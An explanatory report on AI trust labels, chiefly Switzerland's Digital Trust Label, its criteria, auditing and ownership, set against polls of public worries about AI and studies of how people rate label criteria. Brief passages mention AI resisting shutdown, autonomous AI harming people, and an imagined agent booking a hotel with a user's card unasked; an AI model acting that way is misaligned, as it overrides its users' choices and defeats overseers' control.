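# AI trust labels and the concerns people have about AI

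## What an AI trust label is and how it is awarded

An AI trust label is a mark that providers of digital services or AI systems use to show users that they have met a published set of requirements. The idea comes from organic labels on food and energy labels on household goods, which shoppers use because they cannot inspect the farm or measure a fridge's power use themselves. The best-studied label of this kind is the Digital Trust Label, launched in January 2022 by the Swiss Digital Initiative, a non-profit foundation in Geneva. Websites, apps and other online services can carry it, whether or not they use AI. Its requirements cover security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction.

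People worry about more than these four things. The headings clearly cover worries about stolen data and wrong answers, for example, but not about lost jobs. So it matters how closely a label's requirements match the public's worries, and whether the label helps people where the two do match.

### Terms

A trust label, also called a seal or certification label, is based on a list of criteria known as the criteria catalogue. Each criterion is a single requirement, for example that the service must encrypt the data it sends. In an audit, someone, usually an outside firm, checks a product or its provider against the catalogue. Coverage is how far the criteria test for the things people worry about.

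People often confuse trust with reliance. Trust is an attitude, the belief that a system will serve one well, and researchers mostly measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what a person does with the system's output, such as following or ignoring its advice. Someone may distrust a chatbot and still use its answer because a deadline is close. Misplaced reliance means following wrong output (over-reliance) or rejecting correct output (under-reliance). A label that only made people more trusting would probably reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance, because it would not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

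### Kinds of label

The Digital Trust Label is a pass-only mark, and a service must meet all the criteria to get it, as Espinosa (2023) explains in *The Digital Trust Label is awarded to OneLog!*. A graded label instead places each product on a scale, as the European energy label does from A to G. The Swiss Digital Initiative, the foundation behind the Digital Trust Label, first had something closer to a graded label in mind. Its *Digital Trust Label in a Nutshell* (2021) describes a "trust score" and five levels of commitment on a scorecard. By the launch, a single mark had replaced the score. The foundation also planned further layers of detail for users who click on the logo.

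A pass-only mark is quick to read, but it doesn't distinguish a service that barely passed from one that far exceeded the requirements. Grades give more information but take more effort to read. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) found the same tension between simplicity and detail when they interviewed people about AI labels. Their interviewees also disagreed about whether providers could certify themselves or needed a third party to do it.

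Unlike a trust label, a warning label is a notice of a system's faults or limits, such as the line under many chatbots that the answers may contain mistakes. The provider can usually add one without an audit. Notices that AI made a picture or a text are outside the subject here because they concern the origin of one piece of content, not the quality of the system that produced it.

### From drafting to award

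A committee under EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne, wrote the criteria and developed them further after public consultations (EPFL, *A label for digital responsibility*). The committee had ten experts from fields that included business, law, consumer protection and digital ethics (Swiss Digital Initiative, *Digital Trust Label*). At the launch, digitalswitzerland (2022), the association that set up the foundation, named members including the Swiss government's delegate for cybersecurity and an official of the consumer federation of French-speaking Switzerland. The foundation later recruited more experts through an open call. The group that reviewed the 2024 catalogue had 19 members, none listed with a consumer organisation.

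Seven organisations piloted the criteria, including Swisscom, Swiss Re, Credit Suisse, Booking.com and the canton of Vaud. In 2021 SGS, a Swiss testing and certification company, took part in trial audits with some of them. *Progress Update on the Digital Trust Label* (Gädig, 2021) reports that the companies found the preparation manageable, although the audit required detailed documentation. Swisscom and Swiss Re later became the first two holders of the label. Companies often help shape standards they will later have to meet, which tends to make the standards workable. Here it presumably also meant that a requirement none of the pilot companies could meet had little chance of being kept.

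A company that wants the label first chooses one digital service, and the label applies to that service rather than to the whole company. In a first call the company, the issuer and the auditor discuss how complex the audit will be, how long it will take and what it will cost. digitalswitzerland gave a price range of 22,000 to 45,000 Swiss francs.

The auditor then goes through the criteria with the company, using the catalogue, a set of interpretation guidelines and a code of practice. Diana Kaliff, who led the label at the foundation, described the next steps to visiting journalists in March 2023, as reported in Daily Excelsior's *Swiss foundation offers trust label amid growing digital embrace*. The auditor sends a report to the foundation, where a certification committee does a second check and asks the auditor questions if necessary. A company that falls short gets feedback on what to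 improve. The foundation called the committee's members independent experts. In 2022 the committee had three members, two of them from the same consulting firm.

The award lasts three years and includes two quality checks. Kaliff placed these after the second and third years, which would leave the first two years without a check. After three years, the company needs a new audit to keep showing that it meets the criteria.

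David Atienza, who directs a computing centre at EPFL, raised a problem with this timetable in the same article: providers update their software constantly and can hardly repeat the certification after every update. The problem is greater for AI, since a provider may replace the model inside a service several times in three years. The label's criteria partly address this, because many of them concern the provider's standing procedures, which can stay the same when the software changes. Atienza also thought the label expensive and would have preferred a government or an international body to issue it. The closest the label has come to this is an entry in a public catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, OECD's *Digital Trust Label*, which carries a disclaimer that the OECD has not vetted the tools listed.

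Other doubts came up at a panel discussion at the University of Zurich in June 2022, a few months after the launch. According to the Digital Society Initiative's *What are the benefits of the “Digital Trust Label”?*, André Golliez of the Swiss Data Alliance said the process for awarding the label might lack transparency. He also argued that existing law, such as the EU's data protection regulation (the GDPR), might be enough. Sophia Ding, a consultant, replied that the label gave companies a chance to get clear about their own ethical practices.

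Golliez was partly right about the law. Kaliff herself said that the foundation drew the criteria partly from the GDPR and partly from ISO standards, so a company that obeys the regulation already meets a fair share of them. An audit is still useful because users can't easily tell which companies obey. The catalogue also has rules against manipulative design, which go beyond data protection. The process is only partly transparent. Anyone can read the catalogue, but neither the foundation nor SGS mentions publishing the audit reports in its account of the process, so an outsider can't find out how the auditor concluded that a service met the criteria.

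### What is in the catalogue

The catalogue had 35 criteria at launch. Version 3, valid since June 2024, has 43. The counts below come from the 35-criterion list and version 3 (2024) of the Swiss Digital Initiative's *Digital Trust Criteria*.

| Heading | 35-criterion list | Version 3 | An example from version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 12 | 14 | The service encrypts all data that it sends over the internet |
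| Data protection | 8 | 9 | Users can easily withdraw their consent |
| Reliability | 9 | 13 | The provider makes clear where the AI may be unreliable |
| Fair user interaction | 6 | 7 | The interface contains no manipulative "dark patterns" |

Seven of the eight additional criteria are new, and the eighth comes from splitting an older criterion on security flaws and data breaches in two. Four of the new criteria, including the example in the table, are under reliability, and the other three headings each gained one. The foundation drafted the additions with generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) in mind. It said it did so because these systems make it harder to know where an output comes from and whether it is reliable, and because people may treat them as human or rely on them too much.

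The update to version 3 raised the number of criteria that mention AI from two of 35 to 11 of 43. The two older ones concern algorithms in general, with automated decisions singled out. The other 32 criteria in version 3 would apply equally to a web shop or a parcel-tracking page. The term "AI trust label" therefore fits the Digital Trust Label only loosely, even in its current form, because it is a label for digital services with a growing set of requirements for those that use AI.

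### Who runs it in 2026

In January 2025, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, the foundation handed the label over to SGS, which had been the scheme's auditor. SGS's *Starting the Next Chapter for the Digital Trust Label* (2025) calls the transfer a natural evolution and promises to take the label abroad while keeping its standards.

The handover to SGS fits poorly with the case the foundation had made for the label three years earlier. Nicolas Zahn, one of its project managers, argued in SocietyByte's *A label for digital responsibility* (2022) that companies' own promises lack credibility and that a label from a neutral outside body can supply it. He gave independent financing as one reason to trust the label, stressing that the foundation did not depend on it for income. SGS is a listed company that sells audits, and it now quotes the price, does the audit and runs the scheme that awards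 the label. SGS's *Digital Trust Label Certification* web page describes a second check by "a panel of specialized experts", but does not name them or say whether they work for SGS. Many certification companies operate this way, and the change is not evidence of laxer audits, but it removes the original design's separation between auditor and issuer.

It is also unclear which catalogue the auditors now use. When SGS announced the handover, it praised the 2024 update for dealing with AI. Yet in August 2026 its page for prospective customers still offered an audit against 35 criteria, the number from before the update, and left out the two quality checks. The page may be out of date. If the number is right, services are getting the label without any check on most of what the foundation added for generative AI, and users could not tell from the logo.

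SGS's material includes no public count of the services that carry the label. *Launch of the Digital Trust Label* (Zahn, 2022) lists two at the launch, Swisscom's electronic seal and a Swiss Re insurance product. By May 2022 there were five, and fourteen more companies had committed, according to *WEF 2022* (Zahn, 2022). Credit Suisse, Cisco's Webex, the personnel software PeopleWeek and the app of the German insurer wefox had joined by March 2023. OneLog, a shared login for Swiss media sites, followed in June, and Swiss Post dates the label on its "My consignments" service to the same year. None of these eight named holders is a general-purpose chatbot.

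Each label lasts three years, so all those awarded in 2022 and 2023 expire by the end of 2026 unless the holder has been audited again. The number in force may well be lower than in 2023. The label also does not seem central to the plans of its new owner, SGS. The company's October 2025 announcement of a single framework for its digital trust services did not mention the label (SGS, 2025).

### Other schemes

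By February 2021 the foundation had counted more than 50 projects similar to the Swiss label, some already abandoned and others in operation but little used. The schemes of 2025 and 2026 differ most in whether the assessor examines a product or a whole organisation, and in whether ordinary users ever see the result.

The most similar scheme is a seal from Know Center, an Austrian research centre. According to *What is the “Trustworthy AI – by Know Center” Seal of Quality?*, a company can submit an AI tool, service, system or model for assessment and, if it passes, display the seal for 24 months. The seal therefore applies to a product and is visible to the public. Unlike the Swiss label, it is only for AI.

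ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies and responsibilities through which an organisation controls its development or use of AI. An auditor who certifies a company under it examines the organisation and does not vouch for any particular product. Such certificates matter mainly to business customers, and most users never come across one. SGS, which also works in this market, announced in December 2025 that AI Clearing, a company that analyses infrastructure projects with AI, held its first certificate of this kind (SGS, 2025).

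The EU's AI Act, by contrast, makes a mark compulsory for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers must assess these systems against the Act's requirements and give them the CE marking, which is also used on toys and toasters. The assessment concerns the product and the mark is visible, but for many of these systems the provider carries out the assessment itself. Most everyday chatbots are not classed as high-risk, and the duty did not yet apply in late 2026.

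Some newer marks have names similar to those of AI trust labels but serve other purposes. *UK Trust Mark awarded to first five DVS providers* (McConvey, 2026) reports on CertifID, a publicly visible British mark for companies that verify people's identities online. It does not cover AI. In France, Sopra Steria (2026) announced that it had reached level 2, the most demanding, of a label for responsible digital practice. The label grades the whole company, so customers learn nothing from it about any single product. The Swiss association swiss made software offers logos with "+ AI" in them, but these certify that a product is Swiss, not that its AI is trustworthy.

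## What people say worries them about AI

Pollsters have asked many times since 2025 what worries people about AI, mostly in the United States and Britain, and the answers vary a good deal with how the question is asked.

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026, and 52% said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. Only 9% were more excited than concerned. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* puts the concerned share at 37% in 2021. Most of the rise came in the following two years, but concern has kept rising among adults under 30. Gallup also found Americans' attitudes towards AI worsening in 2026, after two years of improvement.

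Ipsos, a market research company, surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in spring 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 52% of them said that products using AI made them nervous, but 59% thought such products had more benefits than drawbacks. North Americans and Europeans tended to be more nervous and less excited than people elsewhere.

The people who write a label's criteria need to know which harms people have in mind and who would suffer them, because general nervousness about AI gives them little to base the criteria on.

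### Harm to the user

Worry about personal data is very common. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 US adults in February 2026 how increased use of AI would affect the security of their personal information. They found that 71% expected it to become less secure and 3% more secure. In a June 2026 survey of 2,055 British adults, published by King's College London, 42% said they deliberately limited how much they used AI, largely because of privacy and security. This is better evidence of worry than a stated opinion alone, since these people say they are giving something up.

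The Digital Trust Label looks well suited to this worry, with 23 of its 43 criteria under security or data protection, but it may address only part of it. Pew asked about the increased use of AI in general, and some respondents may have been thinking of criminals who use AI to trick people out of their passwords, which a well-secured chatbot does little to prevent.

People also doubt what AI tells them. Quinnipiac University polled 1,397 US adults by phone in March 2026 (eMarketer, *US Consumers Are Generally Concerned and Not Very Excited About AI*, 2026), and 76% trusted AI-generated information only some of the time or hardly ever (eWeek, *Most Americans Now Say AI Will Do More Harm Than Good*). But few feel that wrong answers have hurt them. In Pew's February survey, 28% of adults said chatbots helped to keep them informed and 5% said the opposite. Only about half of adults use chatbots,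 so the 28% is more than half of users. Users may be checking the answers, or they may not notice the errors.

The person harmed by an unfair AI decision usually didn't choose the software. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes people as far less comfortable with AI that makes decisions about them than with AI they use themselves. TechSpot reports that 80% of respondents in the March Quinnipiac poll would not be willing to take a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor. A label on such a program would mainly inform the employer who buys it.

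Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025 for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), and 51% were extremely or very concerned that AI would make people less able to do things on their own. In the same survey, 53% expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, and 50% expected it to make them worse at forming meaningful relationships. Manipulation by AI products is not among the main themes Pew reports from people's own accounts of why AI is risky, perhaps because successful manipulation goes unnoticed.

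### Harm to people who may never use the product

Far more Americans expect AI to destroy jobs than to create them. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 71% thought it would lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and 5% expected more. Semafor reports that in a 2026 survey by Bentley University and Gallup, nearly eight in ten expected fewer jobs over the next decade. By contrast, the AI Index reports that over 60% of respondents in Japan, Mexico, Nigeria and India thought AI would create more jobs than it eliminated.

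Many people also fear what others will do with AI. Travis M., writing for the website Clearer Thinking, asked people in the US to rate 16 concerns in October 2025. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control rated clearly highest, and the rest scored close together. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people in late 2024, and two-thirds said they had already encountered AI-generated harms such as false information, financial fraud and deepfakes. ITI's *What does the public really think about AI?* (2025) highlights that figure for translators.

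The high rating for authoritarian control is the most direct evidence that people worry about concentrated power. Most of the other evidence is about trust in companies. Only 27% of people in the Bentley-Gallup survey trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. In September 2026, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Someone can distrust a company without fearing its power, so these figures probably overstate worry about concentrated power.

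Loss of human control got much more attention that September. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) recounts how Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and publicly accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Days later, a senior safety researcher put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. Polls soon followed, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. When Quinnipiac asked which was the greater concern, however, 52% picked humans using AI to do harm and 33% picked autonomous AI agents.

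It is hard to say how much the September warnings changed public opinion. Quinnipiac also found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, about the same share as in March. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that the share of American liberals concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026. Among conservatives it stayed level, at 45% and then 44%. Two readings three years apart can't show how much of the rise among liberals came in September.

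### How the question changes the answer

Polls on human survival show how much the wording matters. The table includes Quinnipiac's September poll, a YouGov poll for Yahoo News, a YouGov poll about technology in general, and a poll from the magazine The Argument that Jain presented in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. All four are American.

| Date | Sample | What respondents said | Share | Source |
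|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1,770 adults | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% | SmarterArticles |
| March 2026 | Adults | They are somewhat or very concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% | YouGov |
| May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% | Jain |
| September 2026 | Adults | They are somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |

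People can be concerned about something they think is unlikely. Someone who puts the chance at 2% can sensibly say yes to Quinnipiac's question and no to The Argument's. But that doesn't explain why twice as many people called the end of humanity likely in the Yahoo poll as in The Argument's. The word "destroy" may suggest something short of extinction, and registered voters differ from adults in general. Whatever the reason, the 73% is not evidence of a jump from 53%.

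People who think human extinction from AI is likely rarely treat it as urgent. In The Argument's survey, only 6% of respondents named AI as one of their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't put AI in their top two.

Answers differ again when people can respond in their own words. In June 2025 Pew asked the 57% of adults who rated AI's risks to society as high for their main reason. The most common theme, at 27%, was the loss of human abilities and connections. Another 18% mentioned damage to accurate information, 17% the difficulty of controlling AI, and 11% crime and other malicious use. Job loss came to 9%, according to New Space Economy's (2025) account of the survey. That is about 5% of all adults, compared with the 71% who expect fewer jobs when Pew asks them directly.

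The 71% is the share of people who expect fewer jobs, while the 9% is the share of worried people whose main concern is jobs. A person can expect fewer jobs and still think something else is worse, so people writing a label need both figures. Personal data appears to be a top concern when people are asked about it directly, but it isn't among the main themes Pew reports from its open question. The wording probably contributed to this, because Pew asked about risks to society, which gives people little reason to mention their own data.

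When a poll asks people to choose from a fixed list of concerns, the results depend heavily on what the list includes. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which 29% chose higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% chose blackouts and 21% chose job loss. Electricity isn't among the main themes in the answers to Pew's open-ended question, which suggests that a concern few people volunteer can rank first when a poll lists it.

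The answer options can also affect the results. In January 2026, Fox News found that 59% of voters thought AI was moving too quickly and 33% thought the pace was right. A month later, Pew's figures were 63% and 19%, with 16% not sure. The share saying "too quickly" was similar in both polls, but some Fox respondents who said the pace was right might well have chosen "not sure" in Pew's.

#### Oneself and society

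People worry more about AI's effects on society than on themselves. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over 20 years, and 31% expected a negative effect on their own lives. In the Clearer Thinking study, 55% were highly concerned about effects on society, while participants were almost evenly split on personal concern. Only 2.4% worried more about themselves than about society.

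In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% of respondents expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of those with a job were concerned about their own. Gallup found in February 2026 that 18% of US workers thought their job was likely to disappear within five years, according to LatestLY. Expecting fewer jobs overall is consistent with expecting to keep one's own, since most workers would still have their jobs if AI removed one in ten. Some commentators see wishful thinking in such gaps. Tamilla Triantoro, a Quinnipiac professor quoted by TechSpot, said people seemed readier to predict a tougher market than to picture themselves losing out.

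The gap over mental abilities is harder to explain this way. Just over half of Americans expect AI to make people less creative, but among those who use chatbots, about twice as many say the tools help their own creativity as say they hurt it. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found the same pattern when testing political messages. The claim that AI makes people "dumber" was unpersuasive because users didn't think it was happening to them, although many worried about children. Either users fare better than people in general or some of them are misjudging themselves, and a survey can't show which.

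Nearly all the Digital Trust Label's criteria protect the person who uses the service. If the surveys are right, people worry less about risks to users than about other risks from AI.

#### AI in general and a named use

A trust label appears on a particular service, so people's views on particular uses of AI are more relevant to it than their views on AI in general. People are often more favourable about particular uses. In Pew's 2025 survey, majorities wanted AI to play at least a small part in forecasting the weather, looking for financial crime and developing medicines, but 73% wanted it to play no part in advising people about their faith. According to the AI Index, 53% of employees said they trusted AI for work purposes in an online survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG.

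*How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a British survey by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes, covers attitudes to eight uses of AI. NatCen, which did the fieldwork, explains that public perceptions vary by application and that the survey let people express both benefits and concerns about each one. The Tony Blair Institute says people appreciate AI that assesses cancer risk. It adds that people with good personal experiences of AI remain concerned about its effects on society, so good products alone might not remove the wider worry.

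### Whether a product label can address worries about society

A trust label arguably can't remove worries about harms such as job loss, whatever criteria it uses. A label applies to one product, but these harms come from many products together, including products that work well.

Translation software that keeps its users' data safe, rarely makes mistakes and is open about its limits could meet every criterion of the Digital Trust Label. Yet the better it translates, the fewer translators its customers need. Stricter reliability criteria would, if anything, increase the job losses.

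Other worries about society fit the argument less well, because a single product can cause the harm. One voice-cloning tool is enough to commit fraud, and one badly controlled AI system might be enough to cause a disaster. An auditor could sensibly check whether a voice-cloning tool requires the consent of the person it imitates, or whether a developer has tested that its system doesn't resist being shut down. But labels are voluntary and identify some of the better products, while these harms come from the worst ones. A fraudster will choose a tool without a label, and a reckless developer won't apply for one.

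A label can also cover the company behind a product. Fair-trade marks, for example, certify how growers are paid and treated, which shoppers can't judge from the coffee itself. An AI label could similarly require a company to let outsiders test all its models, or to refuse to sell surveillance tools to repressive governments. Labels for entire companies already exist, such as the French one for responsible digital practice that Sopra Steria holds. Such criteria would best suit the worry about concentrated power, since that worry is about companies. They could also backfire a little, because an audit that costs tens of thousands of francs is a much greater burden for a start-up than for a large company. If buyers came to expect the label, it might strengthen the firms that people already distrust.

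Whether a company-wide label would reduce the total harm depends on how the harm builds up. Each fair trade purchase does some good even if most shoppers ignore the label. Electricity use would work similarly, because every customer who switched to a more efficient service would save some power. With job loss, the buyer is often an employer who wants to save on wages and so has little reason to prefer a supplier whose label limits those savings. For human survival, market share may hardly matter. If one reckless developer can cause the catastrophe, taking away half its customers does not halve the risk, though it may leave the developer with less money to build dangerous systems.

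Buyers would also have to act on their worries about society, and the polls give little reason to expect many to do so. In the Yahoo survey, 53% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, yet 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Worry can change behaviour, and 42% of British adults limit their use of AI, but they do so mostly out of concern for their own privacy and security. Many people may not have a choice. In Pew's 2025 survey, 57% said they had little or no control over whether AI played a part in their lives.

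The argument therefore holds almost as it stands for job loss. It is too strong for deception, concentrated power and loss of control, because criteria for products or companies could reduce some of the harm. A voluntary label would do so only to the extent that providers applied for it and buyers cared about it.

The public seems to favour legal requirements for AI. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. In Britain, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the previous survey (Ada Lovelace Institute, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*, 2025). But in Pew's February 2026 survey, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively.

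## How people rate the criteria and whether they say their concerns are covered

Polls about AI in general don't mention trust labels, so comparing their results with a label's headings takes some guesswork. Researchers can avoid this by showing people the label and asking about it. They have asked how important each part of the label is and whether the whole label covers the respondent's concerns, two questions that are easy to confuse.

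People can rate a label's criteria as important and still say that the label doesn't cover their concerns. A parent may consider encryption essential but worry mainly that a chatbot will give her child bad medical advice. She would sincerely rate security close to 100 and say that the label doesn't cover her concerns. High importance ratings show that people consider few of the listed criteria useless. They can't show whether a concern is missing, because respondents only rate what is on the list.

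### The Swiss survey

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) asked people in Switzerland how they rated the criteria of the Digital Trust Label and whether it covered their concerns. They interviewed 12 people for at least an hour each, then surveyed 302 through a market research agency, which matched the sample to the Swiss population by age and gender. To study ordinary users, they chose people who had heard of AI but didn't work with it.

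The researchers wrote six scenarios, three with high stakes (medical diagnosis, loan approval and hiring) and three with low stakes (music recommendations, route planning and price comparison). Each survey respondent picked one of each kind and said how much they would trust the AI in each. They then saw the label, rated the importance of its criteria for AI from 0 to 100, and said whether the label addressed the concerns, challenges or risks they saw in using AI.

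| Heading | Average importance (survey, 0–100) | Interviewees, out of 12, for whom the heading meant what they expected |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 87.7 | 11 |
| Data protection | 85.0 | 9 |
| Fair user interaction | 80.8 | 2 |
| Reliability | 77.0 | 8 |

Respondents rated all four headings highly, and Scharowski and colleagues concluded that the criteria are relevant to AI even though the foundation had written them for digital services in general. But only 55.3% of respondents said that the label addressed their concerns, while 20.9% said it didn't and 23.8% couldn't say.

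With 302 respondents, the margin of error is about six points either way, so the true share could be anywhere from 50% to about 61%. Among those who gave a definite answer, 73% said yes, but that figure is too generous because it excludes people who were undecided even after the label had just been explained to them. Most people who come across the label on a website will know less about it than these respondents did.

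The question also allowed only a yes or no answer, so some people may have said yes because the label covered their main concern, and others because it covered one of several. The six scenarios probably steered respondents towards harms to the person using the AI or being assessed by it, and away from worries such as job losses across the economy. None involved a general-purpose chatbot. For both reasons, the 55.3% figure may overstate how well the label would cover people's worries about AI today.

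The label may also have improved since the study, which used the older catalogue of 35 criteria, from before the foundation added its requirements for generative AI. Nobody appears to have asked people who had seen the current 43 criteria whether the label covers their concerns. The published importance ratings are only for the four headings, so they can't show which criteria under each heading mattered to people, such as which of the 12 security criteria.

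### What the headings meant to people

The interviews help explain why people can rate a label's criteria as very important but rate its coverage of their concerns much lower. When describing their concerns about AI, interviewees talked mostly about who might steal data, how companies store it and whether third parties get hold of it. The label covers these concerns well. Interviewees regarded security and data protection as minimum standards that a service had to meet before they would consider using it. Meeting a minimum standard can be extremely important without being enough to make people choose a service.

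Some interviewees said the label lacked a measure of how often the AI is right. One suggested a criterion that the system had answered correctly 99% of the time, not just 80%. Others feared that a label without such figures could lead to "blind trust", because users would take it as a sign that the answers were correct. Scharowski and colleagues recommended that labels include performance measures or appear alongside them.

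This makes it surprising that reliability came last in the survey. The likely reason is that the heading refers to keeping the service running, not to giving correct answers. The researchers' example of a reliability criterion is that the provider must safeguard the continuity of the service. People can reasonably care less about an app being offline for an hour than about a stranger reading their messages. The 77.0 is therefore poor evidence that they care less about wrong answers.

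The rating for fair user interaction is even harder to interpret. Only two of the 12 interviewees said the heading covered what they had imagined. The foundation meant, among other things, that a service treats all users equally and doesn't use their data to charge some of them more. A survey respondent who had just read about AI in hiring could easily have given "fair" a high score while thinking of discrimination against job applicants. Twelve people, ten of them women and five of them students, are too few to show how common such misunderstandings are, but the gap between two and eleven is too large to be explained by chance.

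Interviewees also thought security and data protection overlapped, which may be one reason the two headings have such similar ratings. One woman dismissed all four headings as "Beautiful words, but all blah blah blah".

Interviewees wanted to know who wrote the criteria and who awarded the label, and they thought the auditors should have no financial ties to the companies they assess. When the survey asked who should award such a label, the government received 48.7% of the answers, a non-governmental organisation 37.4% and a company 5.3%. The label was handed over to SGS, a company, which is the type of issuer respondents chose least often.

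### Trust before and after seeing the label

At the end of the survey, respondents rated the same two scenarios again, this time assuming the AI had the label. Average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 in the high-stakes scenarios and from 66.7 to 73.3 in the low-stakes ones. Average willingness to use the AI rose from 52.9 to 61.3 in the high-stakes scenarios and from 71.5 to 76.2 in the low-stakes ones. The increases varied widely between scenarios. For example, willingness to use AI rose from 36 to 64 for hiring, but only from 75 to 80 for price comparison.

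This result is weakened by the lack of a control group and by having the same people give both ratings within a 15-minute survey. Between the two ratings, they read about the label and answered questions about whether they would prefer an AI that carried it. Many could have guessed what the researchers were looking for, and some may have raised their scores to match the answers they had just given. A control group that rated the scenarios twice without seeing a label, or after seeing a meaningless badge, would have shown how much of the rise came from the procedure. Later experiments that compare separate groups are better evidence on trust.

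Of the 302 respondents, 214 said they would be more likely to accept an AI's decision if it had a label, but only 167 said the label addressed their concerns. So at least 47 people said a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision but didn't say it addressed their concerns, which is close to what the interviewees meant by blind trust.

The Swiss Digital Initiative, which owned the label, gave the researchers 2,500 francs towards the representative sample and allowed them to use the logo. The researchers state that they designed the study, analysed the data and wrote the paper independently. The sum is small, and a sponsor would have hoped for a coverage figure well above 55.3%, so there is little reason to suspect that the grant affected the results.

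### Thirteen standards for language models

Three of the same researchers took part in a later study of language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Bridging the Knowledge Gap* (Benk, Wettstein and colleagues, 2025) started from 13 broad standards that the researchers had found most often in the literature on trustworthy AI, whereas the Swiss survey had started from a finished label. The researchers asked 12 users what each standard would require in practice and drew 68 criteria from the interviews. They divided accountability, for example, into four criteria: clear responsibilities, truthful answers, a way to challenge an answer with a human, and information about who is responsible for what.

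Next, 379 people on Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, rated the 13 standards from 1 to 100. Privacy came first with 87.3, just ahead of safety (86.6) and security (86.0). Accountability (77.4), fairness (77.0) and performance (75.8) were about ten points lower, and sustainability was last with 61.4.

Privacy and security therefore lead in both studies, although the participants and the type of AI differed. Performance, which is presumably closer to accuracy than the Swiss label's reliability heading is, came more than 11 points below privacy. People seem to put protecting their data ahead of the quality of the answers, at least when they rate the criteria directly.

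Familiarity may account for part of that lead. The interviewees knew most about privacy and data rules, and many had little idea what accountability or auditing would involve. One said they would have named explainability and privacy as most relevant before the discussion, but accountability after it. Since an hour's conversation changed this person's answer, ratings from a 13-minute survey may partly reflect which terms people had heard before.

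Several interviewees also had worries that went beyond the standards they were discussing. One feared that people who asked ChatGPT about everything would stop thinking for themselves, a loss of ability that many Americans also mention in polls. Another imagined asking an AI system to look for a hotel and finding that it had booked one, because it had access to their credit card details. A third said they had no control because nobody could guarantee that a company had deleted their data, and wanted a certification label for that reason.

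The last remark fits a distinction that Benk and colleagues borrow from economics. Users can check some criteria before they use a service, by reading its policies, and others while using it, such as whether it warns them about possible mistakes. There are also a few they can't check even afterwards, such as whether the chatbot has given them a balanced range of views. A label is most useful for this last group, so importance alone is a poor guide to what belongs on it. Ease of use may matter a great deal to people, but they can judge it themselves in a few minutes. A moderately important criterion may deserve a place on the label if nobody outside the company can check it.

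#### Choosing between pairs

In the second part of the survey by Benk and colleagues, each participant saw 30 pairs of criteria and picked the more important criterion in each.

Under privacy, 72% chose protecting their data from access and sharing over receiving clear information about its use. Under transparency, about four in five wanted information about how the provider handles data more than information about the developer, the system or its output. Both results suggest that people care mainly about what happens to their data, and that they often want transparency so they can find this out. Under fairness, the clearest preference was for every user to get answers of the same quality.

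Participants showed no clear preference among the four accountability criteria, with every pair splitting between 41% and 59%. Each pair had only about 76 judgements, giving a margin of error of around 11 points, so none of the splits differs significantly from 50/50. People may value the four equally, but given how unsure the interviewees were about accountability, it seems at least as likely that many participants didn't know what they were choosing between.

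Both criteria in each pair came from the same standard, so participants never compared a privacy criterion with a performance criterion. A label's owner therefore can't use the study to decide whether to spend an extra day of auditing on data handling or on testing the AI's answers.

### Why almost everything rates as important

Direct ratings tend to bunch near the top because respondents don't have to choose between criteria. Someone can give all four headings of the Digital Trust Label a score of 100. Most people also feel that they ought to care about privacy and fairness, and few will tell a researcher that they don't care.

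The Swiss figures show signs of this. Security had an average rating of 87.7 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers spread, of 20.9. One standard deviation above the average would be 108.6, which is well above the scale's maximum of 100, so the answers can't be spread evenly around the average. Many must be close to 100, with a smaller number of low ones pulling the average down. If two people both answer 100 but one cares far more than the other, their ratings don't show the difference. Researchers call this a ceiling effect. Benk and colleagues saw it in their own ratings and took it as a sign that some standards are of similar importance to users. It could equally mean that the scale was too short to show the differences.

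Even sustainability, the lowest-rated criterion, scored well above the middle of the scale. A label's owner who kept every criterion with an average above 60 would have a very long list and no way to tell which criteria to cut.

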